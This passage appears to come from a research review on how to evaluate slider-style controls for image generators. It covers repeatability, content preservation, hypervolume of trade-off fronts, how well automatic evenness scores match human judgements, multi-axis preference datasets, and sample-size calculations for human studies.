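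Work on sliders already uses related measures. *SliderEdit++* varies one slider, fixes the others, and checks how well the images still match captions for the attributes that should stay the same. *Attribute Token Arithmetic* (2026) edits each picture with two attributes at three strengths and scores how much one changes unintentionally when the other is adjusted. *Measured Sliders* (2026) trains for selectivity, using a loss that rewards changing the target measurement while keeping the others steady. Its axes include brightness, saturation and contrast, which, unlike visual appeal, a program can calculate directly from the pixels.

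### Repeatability and preserved content

An average effect can hide frequent failures. Suppose a control raises appeal by 1.0 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the rest. The average gain is 0.4, yet the control fails half the time. A direct measure is

repeatability = share of prompt-and-seed pairs in which the higher setting gives the higher score

The two images in each pair must start from the same noise. The measurements should also show whether failures depend on the prompt or the seed. If a control fails on one seed in four for every prompt, the user can try again with another seed, but if it fails on every seed for a quarter of the prompts, trying again won't help with those prompts.

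Users also expect the rest of the picture to stay the same. To test this, Serrano-Lozano and colleagues show a vision-language model the images from before and after the edit and ask whether anything other than the requested edit has changed. Their measure is the probability the model gives to "yes". The distance between the two images is not enough on its own, because it includes the requested change. They first tried asking whether the rest was unchanged, but the model tended so strongly to answer "yes" that good and bad methods scored almost the same.

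The axis determines what a control should preserve. An appeal control should keep the objects, their number and their positions. A prompt-match control has to change the content when the image doesn't match the prompt, so a fair test of preservation would check only the parts that already matched.

### Coverage of the trade-off front

The measures so far describe one control at a time. With two or more axes, a user also wants a good choice of compromises between them. Cheng and colleagues plotted the front for ImageReward and VILA as the user's weight changed. Hypervolume reduces such a plot to one number, the area that the generator's results dominate above a reference point, or the volume when there are more than two axes.

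Suppose appeal and prompt match both run from 0 to 1, the reference point is (0, 0), and a generator has three settings:

- A gives 0.9 on appeal and 0.2 on match
- B gives 0.6 on both
- C gives 0.2 on appeal and 0.9 on match

Each setting dominates a rectangle between itself and the reference point. A's rectangle has an area of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. B adds the part above A's rectangle, 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.24, and C adds 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.06. The hypervolume is the total area, 0.48. Without B it would be 0.32, so adding a good compromise like B raises the hypervolume substantially. A fourth setting at (0.5, 0.5) would add nothing, because B is better on both axes.

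Hypervolume measures overall quality as well as control, though. A generator with no controls that always scored 0.7 on both axes would have a hypervolume of 0.49, higher than that of the adjustable one. It would be the better generator for many people, but someone who cares mainly about appeal could not adjust it to favor appeal.

Hypervolume also depends heavily on which evaluators supply the scores. In the photorealism and sketch test, *ParetoSlider* reports a hypervolume of 0.247 for its own method with one pair of evaluators and 0.0014 with another. Its method came first with all four pairs tested, so the order is more informative than the values. Adding settings can raise a hypervolume but never lower it, which favours ParetoSlider, with five settings, over prompt rewriting, with three. On image editing, where the axes were following the instruction and preserving the original, ParetoSlider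 scored 0.169 and a set of five separately trained models scored 0.167, with standard errors above 0.02.

Hypervolume also doesn't depend on where along the slider each compromise lies. At the midpoint in the table above, ParetoSlider and Diffusion Blend have the same sketch score, but ParetoSlider has twice the photorealism. Most of that gap comes from calibration, because Diffusion Blend reaches 0.45 on photorealism and 0.16 on sketch at a weight of 0.35. ParetoSlider does have a real advantage further along, since its sketch score is 0.19 when photorealism has fallen to 0.25, compared with 0.16 for Diffusion Blend at the same photorealism.

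### Do people agree with these measures?

The best available check comes from image editing. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues built a benchmark of 300 photographs, each with an instruction that makes sense at intermediate strengths. The instructions are split evenly among changes to the whole picture, to one attribute or region, and to the structure. The team tested seven sliders at 11 positions each. Twenty-five observers then compared 881 pairs of sliders, judging which was better overall and answering "Which one spreads the change more evenly?"

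In the table, "edit applied" is the average probability, according to a vision-language model, that the edit was present at full strength. The last two columns show the percentage of comparisons won.

| Slider | Unevenness (lower is better) | Edit applied | Better overall | More even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniSlider | 0.65 | 0.80 | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| FlowSlider | 0.68 | 0.32 | 14.1 | 27.0 |
| VeloEdit | 1.00 | 0.47 | 57.7 | 61.7 |
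| Diffusion Steering | 1.05 | 0.71 | 61.4 | 43.9 |
| Kontinuous Kontext | 1.15 | 0.43 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| SliderEdit | 1.20 | 0.44 | 42.2 | 35.6 |
| Firefly Tune | 1.38 | 0.67 | 49.2 | 52.1 |

The automatic measure of evenness matched observers' judgments poorly. FlowSlider ranked second on the measure but last with observers, while Firefly Tune ranked last on the measure but third with observers. Across the seven sliders, the rank correlation between measured and perceived evenness is only 0.21. The edit-applied score has a rank correlation of 0.68 with perceived evenness and 0.96 with overall preference. People apparently judged a slider mostly by whether it changed the picture, and a slider that hardly changes the picture can have very even steps. The researchers warn about this and recommend reading evenness only alongside a measure of whether the edit succeeded.

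Seven sliders are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the methods ran on different generators. Even so, ranking controls for quality axes by an automatic evenness score alone would be unwise.

The unevenness score measures distance with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. In a separate test, 15 annotators saw an original and two different edits of it, and chose the edit that had changed more. DreamSim's distances correlated with their choices at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for plain pixel differences and 0.51 for colour histograms. But DreamSim cannot distinguish a requested change from an accidental one. When the instruction was to inflate a ball, the DreamSim distance indicated progress because a white patch had turned red, although the ball was still flat.

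### What the existing human studies tested

In the human study of MCDPO, evaluators ranked images from five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Jang and colleagues drew the study's 100 prompts at random from the Pick-a-Pic test set.

| | Untuned | Diffusion-DPO | Diffusion-KTO | DSPO | MCDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank (1 is best) | 3.70 | 3.28 | 2.98 | 2.90 | 2.14 |
| Ranked first (%) | 5.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 13.1 | 46.5 |

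The first-place rates add up to only 78.9 per cent. They match counts of 5, 7, 7, 13 and 46 out of 99, which would leave 21 cases without an outright winner. Ties are a likely reason. The mean ranks add up to 15, as they should for five images, which is consistent with ties if tied images shared the average of their places. Even if DSPO had won all 21 cases, MCDPO would still have led by 46 to 34.

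With 100 independent judgements, the margin of error on 46.5 per cent would be about 10 points either way. The paper does not give the number of evaluators, so the true margin could be wider or narrower. People seem to prefer MCDPO's images to those of the other four models, which supports the claim about quality. But the study measured overall preference and did not compare MCDPO images made with different settings, so it did not test the controls.

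Human tests of sliders come closer. In *AttriCtrl*'s double-blind study, participants chose the method with the most natural and coherent progression as the intensity changed. Its attributes include realism and safety, which overlap with the usual quality axes. Like the UniSlider study, the *AttriCtrl* study asked people to judge a whole sequence, and someone can like a sequence without noticing that prompt match got worse along the way. *ParetoSlider* has the most detailed automatic tests of a reward control but no human study.

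### Human judgements by axis

Researchers do have large collections of human judgements on separate axes. In 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, released the data behind MPS, the preference model that served as an outside check on MCDPO. It contains 918,315 comparisons between pairs drawn from 607,541 images, each judged on four dimensions:

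- aesthetics, including composition, light, colour and atmosphere
- detail quality, including texture, blur and distorted hands or faces
- semantic alignment, meaning whether the number, attributes and positions of things match the prompt
- an overall assessment

Three annotators scored both images in every pair from 1 to 5 on each dimension. The team began with 210 people and dropped those whose trial answers differed too much from the majority, which left 170 annotators and 28 inspectors. The inspectors checked a fifth of the data and sent back anything they clearly disagreed with. Screening and inspection make the labels more consistent, but screening may also remove people with unusual taste, which matters more for judging aesthetics than for counting objects.

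In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) broke the judgements down further, dividing five dimensions into 18 narrower ones and then into 61 yes-or-no questions. They collected about 3 million answers on 48,000 images. Annotators trained on a document with more than ten examples for each judgement, and their answers were consistent 89.3 per cent of the time.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the answer was "yes". If half of all answers were "yes", two people answering at random would agree 50 per cent of the time, and 89.3 per cent would be very good. If 90 per cent were "yes", two people answering at random at that rate would agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, the standard correction for chance, would be about 0.79 in the first case and 0.41 in the second. Xu and colleagues had to correct an imbalance between "yes" and "no" before training their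 model, so the answers to at least some questions must be uneven.

Neither collection can show whether a control works. About 80 per cent of the pairs in the MPS data compare different generators, so the two images differ in many ways at once. Researchers could still use the collections to improve automatic tests, by checking a judge for each axis against human judgements before using it to fill in a response table. They could also use human labels from the collections to replace some of the reward-model labels in an outcome vector.

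### A study of the controls themselves

A direct test would use pairs of images made by one generator from the same prompt and seed, with only one control changed, set low for one image and high for the other. Raters would see each pair in random order, without knowing which control changed, and say which image is better on each axis. If an appeal control is effective, raters should choose the high-setting image well over 50 per cent of the time on appeal and about 50 per cent of the time on every other axis.

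The number of comparisons depends on the smallest effect worth finding. To tell a true win rate of 60 per cent from 50 per cent, with an 80 per cent chance of success and the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a study needs

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

independent comparisons. Five controls judged on five axes make 25 combinations, or 4,850 answers. If every rater answers for all five axes, 970 pairs of images are enough.

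With 25 tests, at least one false alarm is likely even if no control has any effect. Dividing the 5 per cent risk among the tests to guard against this raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.09, which increases n to about 383 and the total to roughly 9,600 answers.

Showing that a control's side effects are negligible takes more data than showing that it has its intended effect. If a study finds no significant change in prompt match, the effect may be absent or the study may be too small. Researchers have to set a limit in advance and show that the result falls inside it. Showing that a win rate lies between 45 and 55 per cent takes about 860 comparisons when the true rate is 50 per cent. For five controls, that means some 4,300 pairs of images and over 21,000 answers, before any correction for repeated tests. Such a study is large but feasible, since Vafa and colleagues collected 18,550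 ratings for theirs.

Answers about the same images are not independent. If m people judge each pair and their answers have a correlation of ρ, the required number of answers grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five raters per pair and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the study needs 427 answers instead of 194. Those answers would cover about 86 prompts. Using 194 prompts with one rater each would give the same precision with less than half as many answers. Money is therefore better spent on new prompts than on extra raters, although some pairs need several raters so that the study can measure agreement.

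Raters can still confuse the axes even when they don't know which control moved. If they find one image prettier, they may also say that it matches the prompt better, much as attractiveness influenced judgements of fidelity in the study by Mannering and colleagues. One precaution is to have each rater judge only one axis, though this requires recruiting more people. Another is to include pairs with a known difference, such as an image and a copy with one requested object removed. Raters judging prompt match should pick the complete image even when the copy looks tidier.

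Comparing only the lowest and highest settings could overstate how well the controls work. Comparing a middle setting with both ends as well would show whether people perceive a steady change or one sudden jump.

### Can users reach the picture they want?

Pairwise judgements show what a control does, but a user might still be unable to get the image they want with it. Vafa and colleagues tested this with a target-image task. They had a generator make a picture, showed it to a person, and gave that person five attempts to reproduce it by prompting the same generator. The generator could certainly produce the target, so any shortfall came from the steering. HRFD's fifteen-person test had a similar goal, but participants used likes and dislikes instead of prompts.

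The study covered ten generators, including DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with 277 participants and 554 targets. Other people rated 60 per cent of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Some of the progress was luck. The researchers had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the images. With the same number of tries, the model's best result gave 52 per cent of the improvement that people's best results did, and with 20 tries it gave 87 per cent. Any test of sliders needs a similar baseline, because someone who tries five random positions will often find one better than the first.

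In a second experiment, 500 people used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some rewrote their prompts, while others chose to keep the current image or switch to one of two suggested variations. The table gives results for targets made from ordinary captions.

| Steering method | Final image closer than first (%) | Average gain in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7 | 0.025 |
| Choosing among random variations | 62.0 | 0.040 |
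| Choosing among learned variations | 74.2 | 0.053 |

For the learned variations, reinforcement learning set how much the suggestions differed from the current image, depending on the round and on whether the user had just accepted one. DreamSim provided both the training reward and the final similarity scores, so human ratings of the final images would be stronger evidence. Still, real people chose among the suggestions, and changing only the steering method more than doubled the gain.

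Quality controls would suit this task well. The researcher makes a target image with hidden settings, say high appeal and medium realism, and gives the user the same prompt and seed with every control at its default. The test can then record how close the user's final image and settings come to those of the target. If a user matches the image with quite different settings, the controls overlap. Some trials should use a different seed from the target's, since in ordinary use people don't know which seed would produce the picture they have in mind.

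A study comparing sliders with prompt rewriting would need only about 94 independent attempts with each method to detect, with 80 per cent power, a difference as large as the one between 54.7 and 74.2 per cent.
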